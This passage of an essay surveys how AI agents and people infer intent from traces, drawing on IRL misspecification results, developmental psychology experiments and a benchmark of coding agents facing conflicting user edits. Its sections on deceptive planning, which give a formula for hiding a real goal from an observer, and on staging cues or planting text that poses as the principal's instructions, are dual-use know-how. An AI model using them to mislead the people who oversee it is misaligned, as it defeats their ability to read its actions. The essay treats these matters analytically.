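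Their second point is better supported. Every account of an action has an opposite that is about as long and fits the same action. For example, "she wanted the files gone and acted sensibly" can be replaced with "she wanted the files kept and did the opposite of what was sensible". Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't reliably remove the problem.

Coherence has the same limit, since one short rule describes a deliberate deletion and a misdirected one equally well.

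People nevertheless judge what others want and when they have made a mistake all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour.

### What modest assumptions restore

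One such assumption is that the researcher selects the right folder more often than the wrong one. If the agent treats every error rate from 0 to 50% as equally likely, a single deletion of the drafts raises the probability that she wants them gone to 75%. Ten deletions out of ten raise it to 99.95%. The assumption is therefore very useful when the agent sees the same choice many times, but much less useful for a single unexplained change. It can also be false. For example, if somebody has swapped the labels on the two folders, she will select the wrong one nearly every time.

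Skalse and Abate (2022) prove a more general result in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer may assume noisy rationality when the person meets only a weaker condition, that every action has some chance of happening and the best actions are the most likely. With unlimited observations, this observer still learns a reward function that correctly identifies the best actions. An observer who assumes that people always choose optimally has no such guarantee if that assumption is wrong in any way.

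The guarantee covers only the best actions. To correctly rank all the possible ways of behaving, the observer needs the noisy-rationality formula to be exactly right except for the value of β. An agent could therefore learn that the researcher prefers the files gone but misjudge how much she would mind having them back. The agent needs to know both to decide whether to undo a deletion.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a person plans. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this does not rule out the mirror-image account. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned how simulated people with various biases planned.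 This sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong bias, but the errors from the network's inaccurate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

In one example of a wrong assumption, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an assistant that attributed the delay to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the unfinished paper so that the student could write it again.

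Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of a person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. But their construction places the error exactly on the actions the observer sees, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also prove that the expected reward error is at most proportional to the model's error under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that once strengthening a want makes an action less attractive, strengthening it further never makes the action more attractive.

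Hong and colleagues then tested this on simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident, and on recordings of ten real people playing *Lunar Lander*. Players of this game have to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the observer had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The observer's estimate improved as its model came closer to how they really flew, with no sudden failures.

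This is good evidence that a better model of human error helps, but the observer had to learn only one number. The theory also assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, and this assumption sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Misjudging gravity affects a whole flight, whereas typing a command in the wrong window may happen only once and still destroy a folder.

### When the model of the person is wrong

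Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming a single best answer and for how they measure error. Two reward functions can be numerically close and still lead to opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate use a distance from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions produce the same ranking of all ways of behaving and 0.5 that they are nearly unrelated.

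Under this measure, the common models can produce an error of at least 0.5 if the observer is even slightly wrong about how actions lead to results, or about the discount rate, which describes how much less people value a reward the further in the future it is. With unlimited observations, a wrong β does not cause such an error.

An invented example shows how a small error about results can do this. A faulty command keeps or destroys some data with equal probability, and the researcher, who doesn't care about the data, is indifferent to running it. The observer believes that the command keeps the data 51% of the time. A reward of 49 for keeping the data and −51 for destroying it fits her indifference perfectly:

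0.51 × 49 − 0.49 × 51 = 0

With the true probabilities, the same rewards give an average of −1, so the observer would think that running the command harms her. Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 leaves the fit perfect and makes the imagined harm 1,000 times larger. The observer doesn't have to choose such extreme rewards, and a prior that favours small ones would usually prevent it. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of these results, if the true reward function is still allowed.

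In simulations by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*), treating biased people as noisily rational harmed inferences about what they value far more than the biases themselves did when the observer knew about them. In one case, a person who looks at most four steps ahead takes a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person saw both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

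### Options the person never considered

The observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

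The same thing can happen when the researcher needs disk space. Suppose freeing space is worth 5 to her, and losing her raw data subtracts either 3 or nothing from that, with equal probability. She deletes the data, and β is 1. If she saw only two options, deleting the data or doing nothing, and the agent knows this, it lowers its probability that she cares about the data only from 50% to 47%. If the agent wrongly assumes that she also considered deleting a worthless cache of the same size, it lowers that probability to 9%.

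Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mistake that a robot can make about a person's options, with 24 cases of each, in small grid worlds where the person crosses lava to reach a goal. They compared the robot's behaviour with what it would have done if it had known the true options. Most mistakes did little harm on average. When both the person and the robot considered the best option, the robot did slightly better if its list of options was too long, and worse by the same amount if the list was too short.

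The robot did worst when the person hadn't considered the best option on its list but had considered options missing from the list. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list contained everything the person had considered plus the best option. In one of the worst cases, the person considered only two paths, both long and full of lava, and chose the slightly better one. That path was the worst on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that the person liked lava and long journeys.

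Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot assume a long list of options, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. The peanut and cache examples show that a long list also has a drawback. Freedman and colleagues also suggest that if somebody does something the robot thought impossible, the robot should treat this as proof that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

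### False beliefs and temptations that look like preferences

People also act on false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a model that infers a person's wants, beliefs and biases together, and a test of it on simulated people choosing where to have lunch.

In one case, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. An identical doughnut shop is closer to where she started, so a simple taste for doughnuts doesn't explain her route. The model can explain it by hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the café is worth 10 and the doughnuts 6. When the doughnuts are five steps away and the café is seven, the doughnuts are worth 1 and the café 1.25, so she heads for the café. At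 the shop door, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3.3, so she stops for doughnuts.

Beth takes a longer route to the café, one that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen that the doughnuts would tempt her. But the route also leads towards a noodle shop that is closed, so she may have wanted noodles and not known it was closed. Her route alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

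Evans and colleagues then gave the model three lunches by one person, who chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a version without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. The 50 people who saw the same lunches were close to evenly split, with 54% judging that the person preferred the café and a margin of error of seven points. The study compares the model with human judgment, so it shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's but not that either are right.

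The researcher might delete her photographs from a shared folder because she believes an online service has copies. The deletion is deliberate, and may be coherent and tidy. But if the upload failed and an agent assumes she knows this, it will infer that she doesn't want the photographs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model that is wrong about someone's beliefs can fit their behaviour perfectly and still get their rewards wrong. The agent would do better to tell her that the upload failed.

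In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that some biases can't be detected from actions alone. They consider a person who learns by trial and error which of several options works best, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose the person recognises 80% of successes and mistakes 10% of failures for successes. An option that works 60% of the time then seems to work 52% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If the other options are distorted in the same way, the person behaves exactly like someone with accurate perception whose options really do work at the distorted rates, so the observer can't tell the two apart, however long they watch.

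Biechy and colleagues show that intervening can reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount results that contradict what they already believe. The observer makes a person's favoured option fail repeatedly. An unbiased person gives it up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. The test doesn't work for every bias, and few people would want an assistant to break their tools to study their behaviour. Asking the researcher whether she knows about the failed upload is a much gentler intervention.

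An observer can also cause the behaviour it then interprets. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and conclude from the resulting purchases that people really like the products. If an agent keeps suggesting a clean-up until the researcher clicks "yes", her click is similarly weak evidence that she wanted one.

### Acting for an observer

The cases so far have assumed that nobody is trying to influence what the agent concludes. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) study how a storyteller can choose a character's actions to lead an audience to a desired conclusion. They model the audience as inverse planners and search for actions that produce that conclusion. To show that a baby wants a cupcake, for example, the storyteller might have it take a less direct path if the direct one could also lead to some candy.

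Their animations feature a robot and a walking cube of cheese, each of which may want to reach a pink or a green tile. The robot may also want to help or hinder the cheese. When the robot simply followed the best plan for helping, it often looked indifferent, because it had little to do if the cheese could manage alone. Chandra and colleagues therefore scored each possible animation by how strongly it suggested helping at every moment:

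score = sum over moments t of P(robot is helping | everything shown up to t)

In the best animation the program found, the robot pushes the cheese to its tile and then steps back. In one study, viewers were nine times more likely to correctly identify the relationship between the characters in animations made this way than in those made by ordinary planning. Here the performance makes a true story clearer, much as people sometimes leave objects as sincere messages.

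The same method can produce misleading actions. For a plot twist, Chandra and colleagues asked for a robot that seems helpful in the first half and hostile in the second. The robot pushes the cheese to its tile, just as a helper would, but then keeps pushing until the cheese is trapped against a wall.

The storytelling program had more control than a real deceiver, because it could also choose where the characters started and whether the cheese's uncertain moves succeeded. But its search needed only a model of how the audience draws conclusions, and anyone who knows how an agent weighs coherence, scope and tidiness has such a model of that agent.

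### Hiding one goal behind another

Deceptive planning is planning with a second aim, which is to keep an observer from recognising the real goal. The planner can look for a plan that minimises:

cost of the plan + λ × P(real goal | what the observer sees)

The number λ measures how much effort secrecy is worth. A deceiver can act as if pursuing a false goal, or take only steps that suit several goals equally well.

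Suppose a colleague wants to remove a log that records his mistake. Deleting only the log would look suspicious, so he deletes every file more than a year old, which removes the log and four others. Either deletion takes one command, so the disguise adds almost no effort.

An agent that compares how much effort plans take will probably be misled, because it counts actions that a goal doesn't need as evidence against that goal. Suppose it starts with a 90% probability that he was doing ordinary tidying and a 10% probability that he wanted to remove the log. It assumes that tidying follows one of 50 equally likely rules, and that someone who wanted the log gone would delete those other four files only one time in 1,000. The probability that he wanted to remove the log then falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

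Suppose the agent assumes that half the people who want the log gone would disguise the deletion as a clean-up, and that they would be equally likely to choose any of five rules that include the log. The same deletion then raises the probability from 10% to about 36%.

Honest people also delete old files. If only one person in 1,000 had a reason to remove the log, the probability of a cover-up would be about 0.5%, even after allowing for disguise. An agent that treated every clean-up as a possible cover-up would mostly bother honest people.

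### When tidiness is staged

In the earlier example of the missing temporary files, a tidy project index raised the probability of a deliberate deletion from 67% to 94%, given probabilities of 0.8 for a tidy index after a deliberate deletion and 0.1 after a misdirected command. But a colleague who ran the command in the wrong folder might notice the loss and edit the index to make it look planned. The deletion would still be an accident, with a deliberate edit on top. The value of the tidy index depends on how often people do this:

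| Share of accidents that somebody covers up | P(tidy index given an accident) | P(deliberate deletion given a tidy index) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 94% |
| One in ten | 0.19 | 89% |
| Half | 0.55 | 74% |
| All | 1.00 | 62% |

In the last row, the tidy index is slight evidence against deliberate deletion, because people who delete files on purpose sometimes forget to tidy the index, while people covering up an accident never forget.

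Relying on a cue gives people a reason to fake it. Suppose a tidy index raises the chance that the agent leaves the loss alone from 30% to 90%, and avoiding blame is worth 10 to the colleague. Editing the index then takes him a few seconds and is worth 6 to him. If the agent stopped relying on the index, the colleague would gain nothing from editing it, and a tidy index would become more informative again. So how far an agent can trust a tidy index depends partly on who knows that the agent relies on it.

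The same problem affects words, since somebody can plant text in a file that looks like an instruction from the principal.

Cues are more reliable when they are harder for a deceiver to produce than for an honest person. Anyone who can edit the project can tidy its index, but the colleague can't easily alter a log on a computer he can't access or answer a message sent to the researcher's phone.

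## Experiments on how people read traces

Researchers often test programs that infer the past by comparing their answers with people's, as Chandra and colleagues did with the half-spelled word, so it matters what people can tell from a trace and what they get wrong. The easiest task is noticing that someone was there, which even infants seem able to do.

### Order as a sign that someone was there

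Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010), in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order*, tested whether infants expect order to come from people and other animate beings. They relied on infants' tendency to look longer at things that surprise them. In one of the experiments, described in *Making messes brings babies closer to people* (2014), infants aged 7 and 12 months watched videos of a ball rolling towards some blocks behind a screen. When the screen came down, the ball had either tidied the blocks or scattered them. Some infants saw a ball that had eyes and seemed to move by itself, and others saw an ordinary ball that rolled across without stopping.

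The 12-month-olds looked longer when the ordinary ball had tidied the blocks than when it had scattered them, but they looked about equally long at both results when the ball had eyes. The 7-month-olds showed no consistent difference. The same contrast later appeared between a mechanical claw and a human hand.

Newman and colleagues also questioned children aged four to six. Scientific American's *"Natural Theologians" Are God's Psychoanalysts* retells the story they used, in which a boy called Billy goes out and his things change while he is away. Children told that the wind had changed them always pointed to the disordered pile, while those told that his older sister had done it chose the ordered and disordered piles equally often. Yale Scientific's *Through the Eyes of Children* reports that the children struggled to explain their answers and mostly just described the piles again.

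On this view, people can make either order or disorder, but wind and rolling balls make only disorder. Order is therefore much stronger evidence for a person than disorder is against one. If a person leaves things in order half the time and the wind does so one time in twenty, an orderly result is ten times as likely from a person as from the wind, while a disorderly result is only about twice as likely from the wind as from a person. By the same reasoning, an untidy loss of files is weak evidence that nobody deleted them.

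The infants' equal looking times are harder to interpret than their surprise at the ordinary ball, because infants with no expectations would also look equally long. Infants also use signs other than order. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, found that infants aged 7 and 10 months used the motion of a beanbag, which can't throw itself, to infer where an unseen hand was, but did not infer the position of an inert toy in the same way.

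### When something else explains the order

Observers might link order with people simply because they have often seen the two together. If so, the link should hold whatever else they know. The subtitle of Keil and Newman's *Order, Order Everywhere, and Only an Agent to Think* (2015) calls this link a "cognitive compulsion". Alternatively, observers may be reasoning about causes. If so, they should stop inferring that a person was responsible once they know of another cause that would produce the same order.

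*Entropy, order and agency* (Schachner and Kim, 2018) reports an experiment designed to separate these two accounts. Sixty adults watched videos of a musical staircase on which each step plays a different note. They learned that a pipe at the top could release either a billiard ball, which just rolls down, or Fred, a cartoon character who moves by himself. A curtain then hid the staircase and five notes played. Participants judged whether the ball or Fred had been there, on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to 2 (definitely Fred).

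Every participant did this with two staircases. On one, the notes run from high to low, so a ball rolling down plays a descending scale. On the other, the notes are out of order. The table gives the average ratings.

| Notes heard | Staircase where a ball plays a descending scale | Staircase where a ball plays a jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
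| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

People took the same descending scale as a sign of the ball on one staircase and of Fred on the other. They took even jumbled notes as a sign of Fred when a ball could not have played them.

The ascending scale tests whether order has an effect of its own. On the descending staircase, a rolling ball can play neither the ascending scale nor the jumble. If order itself made people think Fred was responsible, they should have rated the ascending scale higher than the jumble. They rated it slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant. Forty other people had confirmed that both scales sounded more orderly than the jumble. Schachner and Kim conclude that people link order to agents by an inference they can drop.

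For an agent in a shared folder, the equivalent of the ball is any program that runs without anyone choosing the particular result. Even a messy deletion can be good evidence that a person made it if no program in that folder would have.

The staircase was an easy case, because people knew how it worked and had only two causes to choose from. Schachner and Kim also excluded 24 people who failed memory questions about the staircase, so the results describe people who remembered the mechanism. They predict that people who don't know about or don't understand a mechanical cause will infer an agent too readily. They suggest that people could average over the possibilities when the cause is uncertain.

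An unconfirmed cause can change that average a lot. In the example of the five missing temporary files, a person following one of 50 rules would have removed exactly those five with probability 0.02. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the folder has a nightly clean-up job, and that such a job would remove exactly those files nine times in ten. The probability of the loss without a person is then at least 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Before priors are considered, the loss is therefore at least 4.5 times as probable without a person as with one.

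People can also infer that someone was involved by ruling out accidental causes. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes an experiment with pictures of blocks in a cardboard box that has a hole in the top. Participants judged whether somebody had arranged the blocks or they had fallen through the hole. A program that calculated only how likely the blocks were to land that way by themselves generally matched people's judgments, without any information about what a person might want to build. Ruling out accidents works well for falling blocks because everyone knows roughly how they fall. It is probably less reliable for changes on a computer, since few people know everything their software does.

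### Small flaws and perfect order

Lopez-Brau argues that slightly imperfect order is often a stronger sign of a person than perfect order, because people are clumsy. He asks the reader to imagine two sheets of black paper with rows of holes. If the holes are perfectly regular, they look as if they were made by a machine or with a stencil, while slightly uneven holes look as if someone cut them with scissors.

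He and his colleagues tested whether such flaws attract attention. Participants saw seven or nine small towers of blocks for three quarters of a second and had to say whether one differed from the rest. They were better at finding a crooked tower among straight ones than a straight tower among crooked ones. Their sensitivity, a score based on both correct detections and false alarms, was 2.94 for crooked towers and 2.29 for straight ones. They also responded faster when the odd tower was crooked, taking 0.83 seconds compared with 0.90.

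Crooked shapes might be easier to spot no matter who made them. To test this, other participants saw the blocks with gaps between them, so that they no longer looked like towers. The crooked arrangements were still easier to find, but the advantage in sensitivity fell from 0.65 to 0.27. In a second experiment, where the separated blocks kept their full outlines, it fell from 0.60 to 0.24. Each experiment had 200 participants. About two fifths of the advantage therefore seems unrelated to the blocks looking like towers, and the rest may come from the impression that somebody built them.

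This is only indirect evidence that flaws reveal a maker. Participants did not have to say who or what had built the towers, and the researchers made the blocks crooked by offsetting them at random, with rotations of 15 to 35 degrees. Most people stacking three blocks would place them much straighter. The tendency to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory is more direct evidence, because it concerns what people believe and not just what they notice.

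Flaws are also better evidence of how someone made a thing than of whether they intended it. Factories make their products on purpose, and a person working by hand may make mistakes.

A flaw can help separate the deliberate part of a change from the accidental part. Suppose an agent finds a set of files renamed "chapter-1", "chapter-2", "chapter3" and "chapter-4". The missing hyphen suggests that a person typed the names, since a program would probably have treated all four alike. The person almost certainly meant to number the chapters and probably didn't mean to leave out the hyphen. But this conclusion depends on the agent's guess about the pattern the person was aiming for. If some other program needs the name "chapter3", the person may have left out the hyphen on purpose.

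### Reconstructing what someone did

In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed people plans of small rooms on a grid of 49 squares. Each room had three possible goals in its corners, up to three doors, and a pile of cookie crumbs that somebody had dropped. Participants judged which goal that person had been heading for and, if there were several doors, which door the person had used.

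The researchers compared these judgments with a model that applies inverse planning to a path nobody saw. For each combination of door and goal, it calculates:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = sum over paths of P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The model assumes that people choose paths with noisy rationality. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and the noise is low enough that people nearly always take a shortest route, choosing evenly among routes of the same length. The model also assumes that a person is equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the way, so the probability of the crumbs given a path of n squares is 1/n if the path crosses the square where they were found and zero otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each door and goal, treating them all as equally likely beforehand.

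Here is an invented room with one door.

| Goal | Squares on a shortest route | Shortest routes that cross the crumbs | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | All | 1/4 | 55% |
| B | 8 | All | 1/8 | 27% |
| C | 6 | Half | 1/12 | 18% |

Everyone heading for A or B passes the square with the crumbs, but the route to B is longer, so the crumbs could have fallen in more places. The likelihood for C is low because half the people going there would take a route that misses the square.

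In Experiment 1, 40 people judged 23 rooms, using sliders to show how confident they were in each goal and door. Their average answers correlated with the model's at 0.94. People's answers were uncertain in the same rooms as the model's, including some where the crumbs revealed the goal but not the door.

To test whether people were using simpler clues, such as which goal was nearest to the crumbs, Lopez-Brau and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict people's choice of goal from distances and the number of doors. Even though the model was trained on participants' answers in the other rooms, its correlation with their judgments was only 0.49.

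As with the half-spelled word, agreement with the model doesn't show that people were right. Participants were also told that every door was equally likely and that the person went directly to one goal, both of which are assumptions of the model. Someone looking at a real trace would have to supply those assumptions and might get them wrong.

In Experiment 2, 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken through each of the same rooms. On average, the model gave their paths a probability about 17,000 times higher than a model of random wandering did. The random model is easy to outperform, since hardly anyone would draw a random walk when asked how a person reached a goal. The drawings also predicted the answers from Experiment 1, which is more informative. The share of drawn paths that led to each goal or started at each door correlated at 0.89 with the confidence that the earlier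 participants had expressed.

Each participant drew only one path per room, so the uncertainty appeared only when the researchers combined many people's drawings. Lopez-Brau and colleagues take this as a sign that people sample one possible past instead of always choosing the most probable one. Whether or not that is right, a single reconstruction does not show the alternatives, so an agent that settles on one detailed account of how some files disappeared should produce several more before trusting it.

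Experiment 3 showed 40 people rooms with two piles of crumbs and asked whether one person or two had been there. The model compares single paths that cross both piles with pairs of paths that each account for one pile. Over 15 rooms, its correlation with people's answers was 0.76, lower than in the earlier experiments, while the simpler statistical model's was 0.19. People's answers differed most from the model's in rooms where one answer was probable but not certain. An agent faces the same kind of problem when it finds two changes and has to decide whether one action caused both. People's difficulty with this task suggests that their answers are a less reliable guide for such cases.

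The person presumably dropped the crumbs by accident, but participants could still use them to infer a goal, because where the crumbs fell depended on where the person was going. A trace can therefore reveal what somebody wanted even if they never meant to leave it. Knowing the person's goal doesn't show that they wanted crumbs on the floor, though. Similarly, if an agent works out that a colleague was compressing images when a spreadsheet vanished, it still has to ask whether losing the spreadsheet was part of his goal.

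### What children infer from drawers and missing evidence

Children can also infer a person's state of mind from the traces that person leaves. In *The Signature of All Things*, Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger showed pairs of pictures of a dresser with different drawers open to 35 children aged four to six, and asked them to match a person's state of mind with the dresser that person had left behind. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that children could tell from such pictures whether someone had been looking for something or just playing, and how sure a searcher had been of where to look. A model based on Bayes' rule predicted these inferences well.

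The reasoning depends on what a person in each state of mind would do. A person who knows where the socks are has no reason to open four drawers, but a person who has forgotten does. An agent that finds a trail of opened or copied files could reason the same way. A trail that goes directly to one file suggests that somebody knew what they wanted, while a trail through many folders suggests a search. Neither trail shows whether somebody meant to remove a file that went missing along the way.

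A missing trace can also be informative. In *What happened here?* (2021), Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger asked children which of two bowls somebody had handled out of their sight. The children took account of how hard it would have been to hide the evidence. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give a similar example of an upside-down cup. Lifting a cup full of rice will probably leave grains on the table, but lifting one that holds a few large rocks may leave nothing. A clean table is therefore evidence that nobody lifted a cup of rice, but it hardly counts against somebody having lifted a cup of rocks. If files that people delete by hand normally go to a computer's recycle bin, an empty bin that nobody has cleared is evidence against a deletion by hand, but not against a typed command that bypasses the bin.

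Inefficiency can reveal where an idea came from. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe studies in which people looked at two tracks of the same shape and judged whether one builder had copied the other. People suspected copying when both tracks made the same pointless detour, but not when an obstacle made the detour necessary, because two builders could easily have found that route independently. Similarly, if two folders are missing the same odd selection of files, one person or command probably removed them from both. If only temporary files are missing, the resemblance is much weaker evidence, because many people and programs delete those.

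### Objects left as messages

People leave some traces for others to find. In *People can use the placement of objects to infer communicative goals* (2023), Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger study minor obstacles that people use to ask others to keep away, such as a rope hung across an entrance. Anyone could step over the rope, so it works as a message, like the small objects people use to claim seats.

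In one of their stories, a farmer wants to protect some pomegranates and places boulders in the way before leaving. A hiker then arrives and decides which fruit to take. As Lopez-Brau describes it, the hiker in the model weighs three things:

value of a choice = reward − effort + φ × farmer's gain or loss

The number φ (phi) measures how much the hiker cares about what the farmer wants. It is positive for a cooperative hiker, zero for an indifferent one and negative for a hostile one.

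Suppose the pomegranates are worth 3 to the hiker and some other fruit is worth 2. Having to climb over the boulders reduces the pomegranates' value to the hiker by 0.5, and the farmer would lose 4 if the hiker took them. A hiker who thinks the boulders are there by accident values the pomegranates at 2.5 and takes them. A hiker who realises that the farmer placed the boulders, and whose φ is 0.25, values them at 1.5 and takes the other fruit. The climb alone would not have deterred this hiker, but knowing that the farmer placed the boulders does. If φ were −0.25, the same knowledge would raise the pomegranates' value to 3.5.

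Moving boulders also takes effort, so a farmer who expects hikers to be considerate has reason to place only enough to show that crossing is unwelcome. This helps to explain why such barriers are often so easy to cross.

The researchers compared hikers who took the boulders for natural obstacles with hikers who knew that a farmer must have placed them, and the model closely predicted participants' judgments. They also tested whether people read obstacles that were easy to get past as messages, even without a convention for doing so. Participants in the United States did, as did participants from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging group in the Bolivian Amazon. This makes it less likely that the Americans were only applying what they had learned from traffic cones and airport barriers. In another experiment, people remembered an object's meaning and used it when they encountered the object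 again.

Remembering what an object means saves effort, but it also lets people skip asking how the object got there. A traffic cone that fell off a lorry looks much like one that somebody put in the road.

The boulder story shows why an agent should not judge a barrier by how easy it is to get past. If a researcher makes a file read-only, an agent with full access could remove the restriction with one command. An agent that considered only the effort would treat what may be a request to leave the file alone as a minor technical obstacle. But synchronisation software can also make files read-only without anyone requesting anything. The hikers in the story either knew that somebody had placed the boulders or assumed that nobody had. An agent usually has to work out whether somebody put a barrier there before it can read it as a message, while remembering that people also stage traces to mislead.

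### From presence to intention

None of these experiments asked people to judge whether a result was deliberate. Fred could have played the notes on the musical staircase by falling down it, and participants who said "Fred" would still have been correct. The drawer pictures come closer, since children had to distinguish searching from playing, but people open the drawers on purpose in both cases. A direct test would show people the same kind of result, produced sometimes on purpose and sometimes by accident, and measure how often they could tell which.

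Strong evidence that a person made a change can still leave doubt about whether they meant to. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that a person, rather than a failing disk, removed a file. If people who remove files like this one mean to do so 70% of the time, the probability of a deliberate deletion is 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. An agent that assumed any deletion by a person was deliberate would put it at 90%.

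People also tend to see agents where there were none. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that some researchers consider this tendency innate, and that it leads people to credit supernatural beings with things they can't otherwise explain. Psychologists describe a related bias towards assuming that everything people do is deliberate.

*Motion, identity and the bias toward agency* proposes a reason why the tendency might persist. To recognise a toy as the same one after somebody has moved or altered it, a child has to assume that something caused the change. If the child assumes by default that the cause is an agent, they will imagine an unseen agent every time a familiar object turns up in a new place. This is a theoretical proposal, not an experimental result, but anyone who returns to a changed environment is in the same position as the child.

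Bad outcomes seem to strengthen the bias. *Agency Attribution in Infancy* reports two experiments in which six-month-olds watched a mechanical claw either block or help someone who was pursuing a goal. Infants who had seen the claw block someone later treated it as an agent. Those who had seen it help, or simply open or close a box, did not. The paper cites similar findings in adults, who tend to attribute ordinary events to physical forces or chance but very bad ones to a malevolent agent.

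This bias can mislead people about a loss in a shared folder. If the researcher's only copy of her raw data disappears, the harm to her makes it less likely that she meant to delete it. The harm may make sabotage somewhat more plausible, but sabotage is usually rare, and a failing disk is as likely to destroy valuable files as worthless ones. An agent trained to match people's judgments could learn to look for a culprit in cases where an accident is the better explanation.

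## Controlled tests of coding agents when a user edits the code

Coding agents are easy to test under controlled conditions because a computer can repeat the same task hundreds of times, with and without a change to the files. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user edit the code, as real users often do, while an agent was repairing it.

The main experiment uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The agent receives the project and a description of the problem, and has to change the code to fix it. A program then runs two sets of tests, one that failed because of the problem and one that already passed. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

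### Making a plausible wrong edit

Editing an irrelevant file would reveal little, so Tan and colleagues first looked for the code that matters to each task. They had three models attempt the task and recorded which lines each model read and changed. They then chose lines that every attempt had changed or, if there were none, lines that every attempt had read.

A separate agent, running on GPT 5.5, then made a small edit near those lines. It had instructions to make the kind of mistake a confident developer might make, such as an incomplete conversion of some data, and to avoid syntax errors and obvious sabotage. The edits were nearly always in a single file and changed seven lines on average, compared with about thirteen for the correct repairs.

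Tan and colleagues checked each edit against the known correct repair:

- With the edit alone, the tests had to fail.
- With the correct repair alone, they had to pass.
- With both together, they had to fail.

The last check means an agent can't succeed by writing the correct repair and ignoring the edit. Of the 200 tasks, 150 had an edit that met all three conditions. In another 42, the edit changed the file so much that the correct repair no longer fitted it. Tan and colleagues found no suitable edit for the other eight, so the agent received only messages in those tasks.

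One task is to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites, that causes it to rename a record and then save it to the wrong database. The correct fix is to specify the right database in the save command. The simulated user adds a check that skips the renaming for every database except the default one. An agent that corrects the save command but leaves this check in place still fails.

The edit appears when the agent reads or changes the affected lines. Another model, GPT-4o, plays a user who sincerely believes the edit is right and writes a message to go with it. This happens up to three times, and the program restores the edit if the agent has removed it. In the first message, the user asks the agent to build on the edit. In the second, the user adds that they have already checked this code, and in the third, they insist that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it.

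### Results from nine models

Each of nine models attempted every task three times without the edits and three times with them. The edits lowered the share of tasks resolved by 7.7 percentage points on average.

| Model | Without edits | With conflicting edits | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% | −1.8 |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% | −1.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% | −13.8 |
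| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% | −9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% | −4.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% | −11.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% | −4.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% | −6.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% | −16.5 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the rates shown because of rounding.)

The two models that did best alone also lost the least when a user edited the code. Among the others, how well a model did alone was a poor predictor of its loss. MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max started about one point apart, but M2.7 lost nearly three times as much as Qwen. GPT 5.5's result should be read with some caution because the model also helped select the code regions and wrote the edits. It may be unusually good or unusually bad at spotting its own kind of mistakes.

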